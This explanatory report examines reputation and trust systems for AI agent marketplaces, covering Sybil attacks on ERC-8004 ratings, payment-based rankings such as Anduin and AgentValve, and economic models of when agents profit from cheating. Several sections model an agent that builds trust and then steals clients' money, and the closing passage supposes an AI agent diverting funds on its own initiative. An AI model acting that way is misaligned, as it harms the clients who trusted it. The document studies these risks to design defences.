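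### Agents that choose easy tasks

Suppose Abacus mostly takes printed invoices, while Birch accepts more handwritten ones.

| Agent | Printed invoices | Handwritten invoices | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | 891 of 900 correct (99%) | 80 of 100 correct (80%) | 97.1% |
| Birch | 199 of 200 correct (99.5%) | 720 of 800 correct (90%) | 91.9% |

Birch is better at both kinds of invoice but has a lower overall score. If clients choose by that score, Birch's operator can raise it by refusing handwritten invoices, and the clients who most need a good agent will struggle to find one.

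Exam designers have a method for comparing students who answered different questions. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so an agent loses little for failing a task that nearly all agents fail.

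The adjustment matters most when agents have done different tasks. In *CWE-bench* (2026), every agent attempted the same 250 security tasks four times, so adjusting for difficulty didn't change the ranking. The adjustment did show that the strongest agent would probably fail 66 of the tasks more often than not. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted the model to results with many gaps, because not every agent had tried every task. The fitted model predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. It was tested on the same results used to fit it, so it may do worse on new ones.

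The method needs tasks that several agents have attempted, but two firms rarely send out the same invoice. A directory could give every agent a common set of test invoices, or estimate difficulty from the invoices themselves. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does something similar for coding tasks. It also cites Liu and colleagues' finding that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. A directory could therefore use the time a bookkeeper needs as a rough guide to an invoice's difficulty.

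It could also publish how often each agent turns work down. An agent that turns down handwritten invoices because it can't read them saves its client trouble, but the client should know that the agent's 97% score comes mostly from printed ones.

### Using a record for different work

An agent may also be good at one kind of work and bad at another. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, imagine one agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has done only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, 85% of which human experts judged successful. A client needs an audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent, although the second has much more relevant experience.

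Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each kind of work and giving more weight to results that someone has checked thoroughly. They have not tested this, but a simulation in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* shows the danger of a single score. Dishonest agents built good reputations by writing code, then did bad work in security reviews. The attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time when clients chose by one overall EigenTrust score, compared with 21.8% when clients chose at random. Separate scores reduced the rate to 21.6%, about the same as random choice. The paper's own system reduced it to 2.9%, mainly by taking deposits from proven cheats, but had a false-positive rate of 55%.

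Keeping separate records also leaves less evidence in each one. If an agent has completed 500 jobs without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If those jobs are split equally among ten kinds of work, the limit for each kind rises to 6%. *Data Agent* (2025) offers a compromise by weighting each past test result by how closely the test resembles the new task. For the invoice firm, Abacus's work on other builders' invoices would count almost fully and its work on legal contracts hardly at all. Someone still has to decide what makes two tasks similar, since a printed invoice and a handwritten one may list the same goods and prices but differ greatly in how hard they are to read.

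### Newcomers whom nobody tries

If every client chooses the agent with the highest score, a newcomer never gets a chance to earn a score. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest file-sharers and found that when downloaders always chose the source with the highest score, one member gradually took over most of the traffic. That member differed from run to run, so early luck probably mattered more than quality.

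They then let downloaders choose at random, with better odds for members with higher scores, and reserved a 10% chance for members with a score of zero. This spread the work much more evenly, and the network kept out bad files just as well. *Internet 3.0* (2025) ranks agents separately for each kind of task and similarly adds some exploration, so that new agents occasionally get work.

Avoiding every agent with a low score also makes it harder to find out which agents are bad. In a simulation of Cairn, Chard and colleagues used F1 to measure how well the system identified agents that always gave wrong answers. F1 is 1 if the system finds every bad agent and flags no good ones. It was 1.00 when clients chose at random and 0.94 when they favoured higher scores but sometimes tried others. When clients used only agents above fixed limits for score and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07 because the other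 agents received no new reports. The harm to clients is smaller than this drop suggests, since a bad agent that nobody uses can't hurt anyone. But a good new agent below the limits would also have no way to rise above them.

A firm that tries a new agent suffers the loss if the agent fails, while every other firm can learn from its report without taking that risk. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first. A directory could solve this by sending new agents a small share of low-risk jobs and compensating clients for failures. Short trials can weed out very bad agents, since an agent that fails one job in ten has only a 12% chance of completing 20 jobs without a failure. But 20 jobs are far too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.

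Newcomers can also prove themselves before anyone hires them. Chishti and colleagues suggest demonstration tasks, work in a restricted environment or larger deposits. To keep such tests short, *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses earlier agents' results to find the coding tasks that reveal the most about a new agent's ability. It picks tasks of varying difficulty, because those that look most informative tend to be too hard and too similar.

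Auditions are more practical for agents than for people. Few bookkeepers would check 3,000 old invoices unpaid, but Abacus could probably do it overnight for the cost of the computing. Its operator might use a stronger model for the audition than for paying clients, so it would be better for a directory to mix the old invoices in with real work.

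## How are agents' reputations faked, and what does prevention cost?

The formulas in the previous section assume that each report comes from a real client. Suppose Cobalt's operator opens fifty accounts, names them after imaginary building firms and has them all praise Cobalt's work. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many false identities to manipulate a system. The sellers who bought fake reviews on Amazon had to recruit people to write them, but Cobalt's operator needs only a short program. Honest firms also let their buyer agents leave ratings, so reviews from software won't seem odd.

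John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, showed in 2002 that Sybil attacks are always possible in a system without a trusted central authority, as RNWY recounts. Members of such a system see only accounts, and can't tell whether fifty accounts belong to fifty firms or to one. Many markets for agents will have the same weakness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes "open environments" where agents deal with one another over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. RNWY advises making Sybil attacks expensive and easy to detect, since nobody can make them impossible.

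### One score for everyone

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no reputation formula that treats all participants alike can resist Sybil attacks, except trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. Traupman explains that a formula treats participants alike if relabeling them leaves the scores unchanged. Such a formula uses only the pattern of reports and ignores who the participants are.

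Suppose a market has three agents and 100 clients, and an agent called Cobalt has the worst score. Cobalt's operator creates 103 false accounts, one for each real participant, and has them rate each other exactly as the real participants did. The market now consists of two identical halves. A formula that ignores the identities behind the accounts must give the false copy of the best agent the same score as the original. Cobalt's operator therefore owns an agent that ties for first place, and can sell careless invoice checking under that agent's name.

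The plain average and the Beta formula both treat everyone alike. Personalised scores instead start from one user and follow trust outwards from the people or agents that user already deals with. Nobody the invoice firm trusts has ever dealt with the false half of the market, so the members of that half get no score from the firm's point of view. Cheng and Friedman set out conditions under which scores that follow paths or flows of trust resist Sybil attacks.

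Not every personalised score meets such conditions. In 2011 Seuken and Parkes proved that reputation systems with three particular properties cannot prevent some especially profitable attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* shows that their result no longer holds under stricter definitions of what an attacker gains, and proposes a minimal set of requirements for resisting attacks. Personalised scores also cannot help a new user, who has no past dealings to base them on.

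### Who rated the agents on ERC-8004?

ERC-8004 bars owners from rating their own agents, but accounts cost next to nothing, so an owner can rate his agent from another account. Xiong and colleagues collected all 155,300 ratings on the same three blockchains up to May 2026, as well as the registrations, and looked for reviewers working together.

A new blockchain account needs some of the network's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. The researchers traced each reviewer's first funds back to their source, through intermediate accounts if necessary. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, on one blockchain or across several, as probable Sybils. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what was left.

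| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Two reviewers with the same first funder may still be different people, such as strangers who withdrew currency from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) from the list of funders, but do not describe excluding exchanges. A company that sets up accounts for its customers could also make independent reviewers look linked.

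The method also misses some coordinated reviewers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again. Because the money came through a contract, the shared-funder test alone would not have linked these accounts. It would also miss an attacker who funded each account from a different source.

The flagged reviewers' behaviour also suggests that many of them were programs under common control. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, which was about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of their ratings and posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. The exact percentages in the table may be wrong, but the ratings as a whole could be trustworthy only if a great many of these patterns were innocent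 coincidences.

The purpose of these ratings is less clear. On Ethereum, some look like self-promotion. Flagged reviewers rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid registration file and a declared service. Where such an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ones typically raised its score by about 16 points. But flagged ratings typically lowered scores by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. About 11,800 of the rated agents on Base gave no location for a registration file, so clients had no published way to reach them. Programs probably went through the list of agents and rated each one in turn.

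Very few reviewers offered evidence that they had used the agent. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The researchers also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use. Some of the others may have paid by different means, but it seems unlikely that most of them were customers.

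Removing the fakes would not make the remaining scores comparable. Reviewers mixed the scales described in the previous section, and they used some labels for only one value. All 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" on Base were 0, and all 957 labelled "miner-vouch" were 1. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, average scores on the two blockchains were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

### A better score for less than a cent

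Xiong and colleagues also worked out how many fake ratings it takes to raise an average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of top ratings needed to reach a target *t* is

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up.

Suppose Cobalt has ten ratings averaging 80 and its operator wants to raise the average to 90. By the formula, the operator needs 10 × 10 / 10, or ten, additional ratings of 100. The twenty ratings then total 1,800, an average of 90. Reaching 95 would take thirty additional ratings. An agent with 500 ratings averaging 80 would need 500 more to reach 90, so a long record gives some protection, but only in proportion to its length.

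Most agents in the registry have few ratings, and the average on each blockchain is between two and seven. The median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90. A rating costs only the network's fee, so the median cost of manipulation was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Even Cobalt's ten ratings would cost under three cents on Base. The operator could submit all ten from one account, because the registry lets an account rate the same agent repeatedly, as one reviewer on Base did 1,181 times.

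Attacking a competitor can be even cheaper. If Birch has ten ratings averaging 95, a single rating of 0 lowers its average to 86. The registry also accepts ratings outside the 0–100 range, so a large negative rating can do more damage. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

A score based on the median would stop that trick. Cobalt's operator would have to outnumber the honest reviewers. For an agent with ten honest ratings, that takes eleven false accounts, which still cost only pennies in total. Better scoring limits the effect of each false account, but it does little if accounts remain almost free.

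The money at stake was also small. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total, though that was still 259 times the cost of moving its score. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anybody lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

The standard never guaranteed that its averages would be trustworthy. In Ethereum's original draft, specialised scoring services, networks of auditors and insurance pools were to make sense of the ratings. The later version includes a warning, CryptoSlate reports, that summaries are open to Sybil attacks and spam unless they filter reviewers, and anyone who asks the registry for an average has to specify which reviewers to include. The invoice firm would therefore need to know which reviewers are honest before it could use the reviews. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant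 to rate reviewers did not yet exist, although at least one company, Helixa, calculates its own scores for agents on Base.

### Raising the price of a fake

An old defence is to make new accounts harder or more expensive to create. Traupman mentions systems that require a new user to spend computing power or pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. CAPTCHAs are not much use in a market where honest reviewers are software too. Computing requirements and entry fees apply to everyone, but a fee high enough to deter Cobalt's operator would also deter a small firm that only wants to leave one review.

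Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof that the reviewer paid for the agent's work. Some reviewers already attach such proof, but the registry doesn't check it. Of the 770 ratings on Base that claimed a payment, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. A useful check would have to confirm that the money reached the rated agent before the rating appeared. That can be difficult when payments go through a shared escrow account, which holds clients' money until a job is finished. Of the 669 ratings on Base that gave a payment number, 668 pointed to one such account, so the payment record alone did not show which agent had earned the money.

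A real payment can still come from a fake customer. Cobalt's operator can have one of the imaginary building firms pay Cobalt $50, then reuse the same $50 for the next review, losing only the network's fee each time. A 5% marketplace commission would add $2.50 to the cost of each fake sale, but honest clients would pay the same commission. Requiring proof of payment also excludes reviews from clients who paid in a way the registry can't check, and on a public blockchain it lets anyone see whom a client hired.

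Another recommendation is to limit the influence of each controller instead of each account. Suppose Cobalt has ten honest ratings averaging 80, and fifty false firms each add a rating of 100. The average rises to almost 97. If the registry traces all fifty firms' money to one source and counts them as a single reviewer, the average rises only to about 82. The operator then needs a separate source of money for each account, which takes more effort than paying a fee of a fraction of a cent. But the registry may also count honest firms that use the same exchange as a single reviewer.

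Checking reviewers' legal identities would make the cap harder to evade, but it would also reduce privacy and restrict entry, as described earlier. It would still not guarantee honest reviews, because a verified person can sell a favorable review as easily as an anonymous person can. The people who wrote fake reviews on Amazon were real customers with real accounts.

Reviewers could also put down a deposit and lose it if someone proves their rating was false. Suppose ten false ratings would earn Cobalt's operator an extra $1,000, and investigators catch one false rating in five. The operator would lose two deposits on average, so each would have to be more than $500 to make the attack unprofitable. An honest firm earns nothing by leaving a review and is unlikely to risk that much, especially if the investigators sometimes make mistakes. Somebody also has to judge the disputes, which brings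 back the central authority that open registries try to avoid.

A sensible deposit varies a lot with the job. One participant in an Ethereum forum discussion of ERC-8004 argued against building in a fixed deposit scheme because it would not suit the wide range of things agents do. Independent checks may also not suit small jobs. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators in a related Ethereum proposal may require a minimum of about $1, while a typical payment between agents is one cent.

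### Anduin: following the money

Ramji and colleagues at Circle, a payments company that issues the digital dollar USDC, wanted a ranking that needs no reviews, deposits or identity checks but is still expensive to fake. Their system, Anduin, uses only past payments. They tested it on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service as part of the request. Most x402 payments use USDC, so Circle has an interest in the market's success.

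Their data cover 66 million payments between 23 March and 26 August 2026, from about 163,000 buyers to 50,000 providers. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

To recommend a new provider to a buyer, Anduin finds other buyers who have paid the same providers as this buyer. The candidates are the providers that those other buyers have paid and this buyer has not. Each candidate's score depends on how much money connects it to the buyer through this chain of payments.

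Suppose the invoice firm has paid $4 to a scanning service. A bricklaying company has paid $8 each to the scanning service and Abacus, and a tiler has paid each of them $1. We can picture each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid. Water runs from the firm to the scanning service, on to the bricklayer and the tiler, and from them to Abacus. In the simplest version of Anduin, the firm's $4 pipe is the narrowest point, so Abacus scores 4. Another version widens the firm's pipe when several buyers connect it to the same candidate. Here two buyers do, so the pipe doubles to 8 and Abacus scores 8. This version worked best overall, because it rewards agreement between buyers and produces fewer ties.

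Cobalt's operator wants to appear on the firm's list. He can make the pipes between false firms and Cobalt as wide as he likes, because he is paying himself. But the false firms must also pay the scanning service to connect to it, and he doesn't get that money back. To give Cobalt a score of 8, they must pay the scanning service at least $8 in total, however many of them there are. Ramji and colleagues prove that, in every version of Anduin, a fake provider's score cannot exceed what the attacker has paid to honest providers.

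The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. If Cobalt's operator also owned the scanning service, the payments would come back to him and the attack would again cost only fees. The scanning service could also secretly refund part of the money in exchange for the extra business. Even if the service is honest, the attacker could use or sell the scans, so his real loss may be smaller than the amount he pays.

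To test the rankings, the researchers took 90 days of payments up to 21 June and looked at which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They then calculated what an attacker would have to spend to put a fake provider first, or in the top 25, on every buyer's list. The lists averaged 381 candidates. In the table of results, "co-buyers" are other buyers who share a provider with the buyer looking for a recommendation.

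| Ranking method | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount co-buyers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin's accuracy rises to 23.6% with a different formula that reduces the weight of very large payments. With either formula, it is much more accurate than ranking by usage but hardly more accurate than counting co-buyers, which is roughly how shops recommend products to "customers who also bought" something. Anduin's main advantage is that it costs 23 times as much to manipulate as the co-buyer method. Reaching the top of a usage ranking costs far more, because a fake provider would have to overtake a few that have millions of payments. But a place in the top 25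 is cheap, and the ranking is a poor guide to what a particular buyer needs.

The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the buyers in the test had spent in those 90 days. An attacker could reach the top of the largest buyer's list for only $291, about 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. A place in the top 25 on everyone's list costs little more than 1% of their spending. A buyer agent that looks at several options before choosing therefore gets much less protection than one that always takes the first.

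The protection also depends on how much buyers have already spent, which may be far less than they could lose on their next purchase. Stealing a few one-cent payments would not repay an attack that costs thousands of dollars. But if the invoice firm has spent only a few dollars through x402 and is about to choose an agent for a $10,000 job, faking a recommendation for that firm could be well worth the cost.

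The test covered only a small part of the market. Of about 137,000 buyers in the 90-day period, 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days, and 813 of those paid an established provider that was new to them. These buyers were unusually active, so the results may not apply to everyone else. Anduin also can't help a buyer who has never paid anyone, and it can't rate a new provider until one of the buyer's co-buyers has tried it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers, but somebody would have to compile it.

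The test's main limitation is that it measured whether Anduin could predict buyers' choices, and buyers don't always choose well. If hundreds of firms hire the same careless invoice checker because it is cheap, Anduin will recommend it to similar firms, and each new customer will count as a success in the test. A payment also counts in a provider's favour even if the work was terrible. Just over half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment. Some of those buyers probably needed the service only once, but others may have left because they were disappointed.

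Repeat business is better evidence of satisfaction. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider instead of the amount paid, Anduin ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers, its best result. They left this version out of their main estimates of attack costs because an attacker would mostly need time rather than money, and they had no good way to put a price on waiting. Even repeat customers can be wrong about a credence good, since a firm that never discovers the duplicates Cobalt missed will keep paying it every month.

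### AgentValve: limiting the loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) also traces trust through past dealings, but uses it to decide how much money a buyer may put at risk. Each participant gives others a trust limit in dollars. If the invoice firm trusts the scanning service up to $200, and the scanning service trusts Cobalt up to $50, the firm can pay Cobalt at most $50 through that connection. While the job is under way, AgentValve reserves that $50 of trust so that nobody else can use it.

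The firm rates the work once it is done. If the firm is satisfied, AgentValve releases the reserved trust and adds $50 to the firm's own trust in Cobalt. If the verdict is neutral, it only releases the reserved trust. If the verdict is bad, it removes the $50 of trust from every link between the firm and Cobalt, which reduces Cobalt's ability to cheat anyone else.

This limits losses, and false identities cannot raise the limit. Suppose honest participants have two trust links to a group of cheats, each limited to $10. The most they can have at risk with the whole group at any moment is $20. The cheats can create thousands of accounts and declare unlimited trust in one another, but every payment still has to pass through one of the two $10 links. In simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at its limit. It grew in proportion to the number of identities under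 two other policies, which set how much clients could pay a provider by its total good reports.

New providers get their first trust by paying a nonrefundable fee. A provider that pays $50 gets a $50 limit, so a cheat who joins only to steal can't take more than he paid. The trust comes from TrustRoots, a few honest participants whom somebody has to choose when the system starts, as with EigenTrust.

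AgentValve's main drawback is that it rejects honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from real Ethereum payments between January and August 2026, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. For 44% of attempted payments, the network did not contain enough trust between the two sides, however the system routed the payment. Limits on the length and number of routes, which reduce the work of checking, ruled out others. Even with the most generous settings, only half of the payments went through. Almost all went through in larger simulated networks with more links, so the success rate may improve as a market grows.

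AgentValve also charges for each check. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, depending on network fees. That is reasonable for checking a monthly invoice but far too much for an x402 payment, which is typically one cent. Anduin, by contrast, doesn't require any change to the payments or require either side to join anything.

Dishonest buyers can also hire honest agents and falsely complain about them, which can destroy trust that other buyers need. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the number of links in each route. If the cap is six, dishonest buyers can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest participants for every dollar they have paid to honest agents. Buyers can also tie up trust temporarily by withholding their verdicts, a problem Zhang and colleagues have not yet solved.

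They also say that the cap limits the money at risk at any one moment, but not losses over time. Cobalt can do good work on small jobs until clients trust it with large ones, and then cheat. It may not even need to start honestly, because if a client gives no verdict before the deadline, AgentValve counts it as neutral and makes the trust available again. An agent whose failures go unnoticed can therefore repeat them. If the invoice firm never learns that Cobalt missed a duplicate, it will probably say it was satisfied with its $50 check, and AgentValve will let it pay Cobalt up to $100 next time.

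## When is a good name worth more to an agent than cheating?

Whether Cobalt's operator profits from building up trust and then betraying it depends on how much he would have earned by keeping his good name.

### Honest sellers need a profit to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market without courts, where buyers can punish a bad seller only by leaving. They assumed the harshest form of this punishment, in which every buyer knows about any cheating by the next purchase, nobody buys from the cheat again, and he can't come back under a new name.

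Even this does not keep sellers honest if competition has pushed prices down to cost. A seller who only breaks even loses nothing when his customers leave, so he has no reason not to sell them poor goods at the price of good ones. Buyers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality. To get anything better, they have to keep paying honest sellers a premium above cost, and the future premiums, discounted to today's money, must be worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler found the same idea in Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals.

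Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that the premium also repays sellers for the cost of building a reputation. In his earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the premium equals the interest rate multiplied by the amount a seller saves by cheating.

Suppose careful invoice checking costs Abacus's operator $40 a month, careless checking costs $10, and interest is 1% a month. A trusted careful checker charges $40.30, which covers the $40 cost plus a premium of 1% of the $30 difference. A newcomer can charge only $10, because nobody knows yet whether he is careful. If he does careful work anyway, he loses $30 in his first month, and the 30 cents he earns every month afterwards is interest on that $30.

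The premium is so small because clients know the quality of each month's work by the following month. If they needed a year to find out, it would rise to $3.80. If they had only a three in ten chance of noticing each month, it would be $1. If the chance were three in a thousand, it would be $100, which is more than the work costs. No premium is high enough if clients never find out, so this way of keeping sellers honest is least useful for credence goods.

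### Honest newcomers pay for free names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked what happens when a cheat can come back under a new name. In their model, many players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the partner loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

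If names are permanent, players can punish cheats in the next round and treat everyone else well, including newcomers, but if players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating whenever anyone cheats, but then a single typing error would end cooperation across the whole market.

In one arrangement that survives occasional mistakes, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players sometimes take advantage of them. A cheat who starts again as a newcomer has to go through this again, which removes his reason to cheat. If 10% of players leave after each round, the arrangement wastes about 5% of what everyone could have gained together. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes.

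Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. A new AI agent could do its first jobs at a discount, which at least benefits the clients, whereas nobody benefits if clients refuse to hire newcomers. Putting newcomers at a disadvantage conflicts with the earlier idea that a directory should give new agents some work and compensate clients when those agents fail. The easier a directory makes things for newcomers, the less a cheat loses by starting over as a newcomer.

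An entry fee is a more direct form of dues, but people differ in how much they can afford. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a dollar matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones, so a fee large enough to stop the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out.

Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one pseudonym per market, with no replacements. An issuer could do this but would then know who is behind every name. They avoid this with a blind signature, a cryptographic method they compare to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant puts a new pseudonym inside the envelope and signs the outside with her real name. The issuer checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the pseudonym. The issuer knows that she has a pseudonym but not which one, although it might guess if she starts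 using it immediately.

This works for people, but an operator can set up a second company and apply again. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that clones itself and takes new credentials after a penalty to a "phoenix company", which owners set up to escape an old firm's debts. It suggests requiring some agents to have registered capital or insurance, so that there is money to pay for the damage even if they change names.

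### How long must rebuilding take?

A simplified example shows how slow a cheat's return has to be. Suppose Abacus starts paying the invoices it approves, so $1,000 of clients' money passes through it every week. The operator keeps 5%, or $50, after his costs. He values a dollar next week at 99 cents today. If he stays honest indefinitely, his income is worth

50 / (1 − 0.99) = $5,000.

He could instead steal one week's $1,000. If he could never return to the market, this would be foolish. But suppose he comes back as Agate, earns nothing until *T* weeks after the theft, and then does as well as before. Agate's future income is worth 0.99ᵀ × $5,000 today, so honesty is better only if

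1,000 + 0.99ᵀ × 5,000 < 5,000.

Therefore, 0.99ᵀ must be below 0.8, so rebuilding must take at least 23 weeks. If Agate can win the clients back in three months, the theft is profitable, and so is repeating it under a third name.

Small changes to the example can greatly lengthen the rebuilding time needed to deter theft. If competition or higher costs reduce the operator's profit from $50 a week to $20, the name is worth only $2,000 and rebuilding it must take 69 weeks. If the profit stays at $50 but clients have only a three in ten chance of discovering the theft, rebuilding must take 103 weeks, about two years. Clients would probably notice if a whole week's money disappeared, but could easily miss a small amount added to each bill.

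A stake helps by reducing the gain from cheating. If the operator loses a $200 deposit when he steals, he gains only $800, and rebuilding his reputation needs to take only 18 weeks to deter him. This ignores the cost of tying up the deposit. If that cost is 1% a week, or $2, honest work is worth slightly less to him, and rebuilding needs to take 19 weeks.

### Why a better name can be more tempting

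In this example, the size of the business does not affect the answer, because doubling it doubles both the possible theft and the honest income. But an agent's business usually grows with its reputation, while a new name starts with little business, however much the old one had. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli include this in their model in *Tempting the Agent*.

In the model, a reputation consists of a score and the depth of the record behind it, each between 0 and 1. Together these determine how much business the agent gets from clients. In the numerical version, the agent's business, as a share of the maximum, is the square root of the product of score and depth. An agent with a score of 0.9 gets 30% of the maximum business if its record has a depth of 0.1, and 90% if the depth is 0.9.

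In each period the agent either works honestly or betrays its clients once. If it is honest, it also chooses how much effort to make, and better work raises its future score. The payoffs for the period are

honest income = fee × business − cost of tying up the stake − cost of effort

gain from betrayal = (share it can steal − stake) × business − cost of re-entry,

where the stake is a share of the business. After a betrayal the agent continues from a worse position, with either a new name or a damaged old one. It chooses whatever brings the most money over its whole future.

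A good reputation therefore makes honesty more valuable, but it also gives the agent more to steal. Gatta and colleagues obtain an exact answer for a limiting case in which reputations hardly change from one period to the next. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

share it can steal > fee / (1 − discount factor).

The right-hand side is the present value of all future fees on a dollar of business per period. In the Abacus example, that is $5 for each dollar the operator could steal, so a better reputation makes him more honest.

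The result can go the other way. In one of the paper's numerical cases, the agent can steal 70% of its business, earns a 6% fee, and values the next period at 0.9 of the current one. Future fees on a dollar of business are then worth only 60 cents, which is less than the 70 cents it can steal. If we set the maximum business at $1,000 per period, re-entry costs $50 and a new name gets only $10 of business. The limiting formula then gives these values, with the cost of tying up a stake at 3% per period:

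| Agent | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| $200 of business, no stake | $120 | $95 |
| $1,000 of business, no stake | $600 | $655 |
| $1,000 of business, 10% stake | $570 | $555 |

Without a stake, the smaller agent stays honest and the most successful one cheats. The successful agent discounts the future so heavily that it cheats even though it will earn almost nothing under its new name. A discount factor of 0.9 would be extreme for a period of one week, but less extreme for an agent that clients rarely hire. Gatta and colleagues note that the factor moves closer to 1 as clients arrive more often.

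The agent with the best record may also have the most to gain from a single theft, so the invoice firm cannot assume that it is the safest one to trust with money.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer for reputations that change faster. They calculated the share of combinations of score and depth in which the agent gains by cheating. This share generally fell as the stake rose or as the agent cared more about the future. Their formula was almost exact for very slow changes in reputation and less accurate for faster ones. In some of the faster cases, a better reputation increased the temptation to cheat at some levels and reduced it at others.

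Cheating was generally profitable in fewer cases when the agent had to start again under a new name than when it could keep the old one, because an agent with a long record loses little from one bad report. If Abacus has 500 good reports and one client reports a theft, the Beta formula still gives it a score above 0.99. Whitewashing helps a cheating agent only when its old name has become worse than a new one. A directory therefore has to make proven theft count for much more than an ordinary bad review, and make new names hard to establish.

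### What stakes cost honest agents

In the same numerical case, reputation alone does not deter the largest agent from cheating, but it reduces the stake needed to make cheating unprofitable by almost 90%. The agent would need a stake of about $608 if it considered only the current period, but about $79 is enough when it also considers the future.

These figures assume that whoever judges disputes always catches a cheat. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to deposits partly because a fee needs no such judge.

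Stakes are also costly for honest agents, who can't use the money for anything else. If this cost is high enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat, because it reduces the income an agent would lose by cheating. Gatta and colleagues showed that, in the limiting case, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as honest work remains profitable. They did not analyse stakes so large that tying up the money costs more than the fee, but they suspect that such stakes could be counterproductive.

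Stakes may also reduce the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues proved that a larger required stake does not increase the effort of an agent that never cheats, and may reduce it. The larger stake makes extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to work for a better score. For a similar reason, effort tends to fall once the score is high, although it tends to rise with the depth of the record.

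They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A marketplace can also pay interest on deposits, or accept assets that the operator has little other use for. Even so, an honest small operator may be unable to raise the money.

### Who makes the decision?

In the model, the same "agent" collects fees and decides whether to steal. For most AI agents today, those roles belong to different parties. Abacus's operator receives the fees and owns the $5,000 reputation, while the AI system decides what to do with each invoice. If the operator tells Abacus to pad the bills, the theory applies to him as it would to any other business owner. If Abacus sends the money elsewhere on its own initiative, it may have done so without considering the operator's future income.

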